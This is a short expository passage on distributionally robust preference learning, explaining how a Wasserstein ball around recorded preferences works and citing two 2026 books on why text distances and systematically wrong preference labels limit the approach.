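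A Wasserstein ball can also include unrecorded preferences that are close to recorded ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to robust control, with shifted preferences in place of shifted dynamics. Distance has a clearer meaning for robot positions than for sentences, which can differ by a single "not" and require opposite judgements. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen distance may not match what people consider similar. It adds that preference labels can be systematically wrong, and a larger radius does not correct this.
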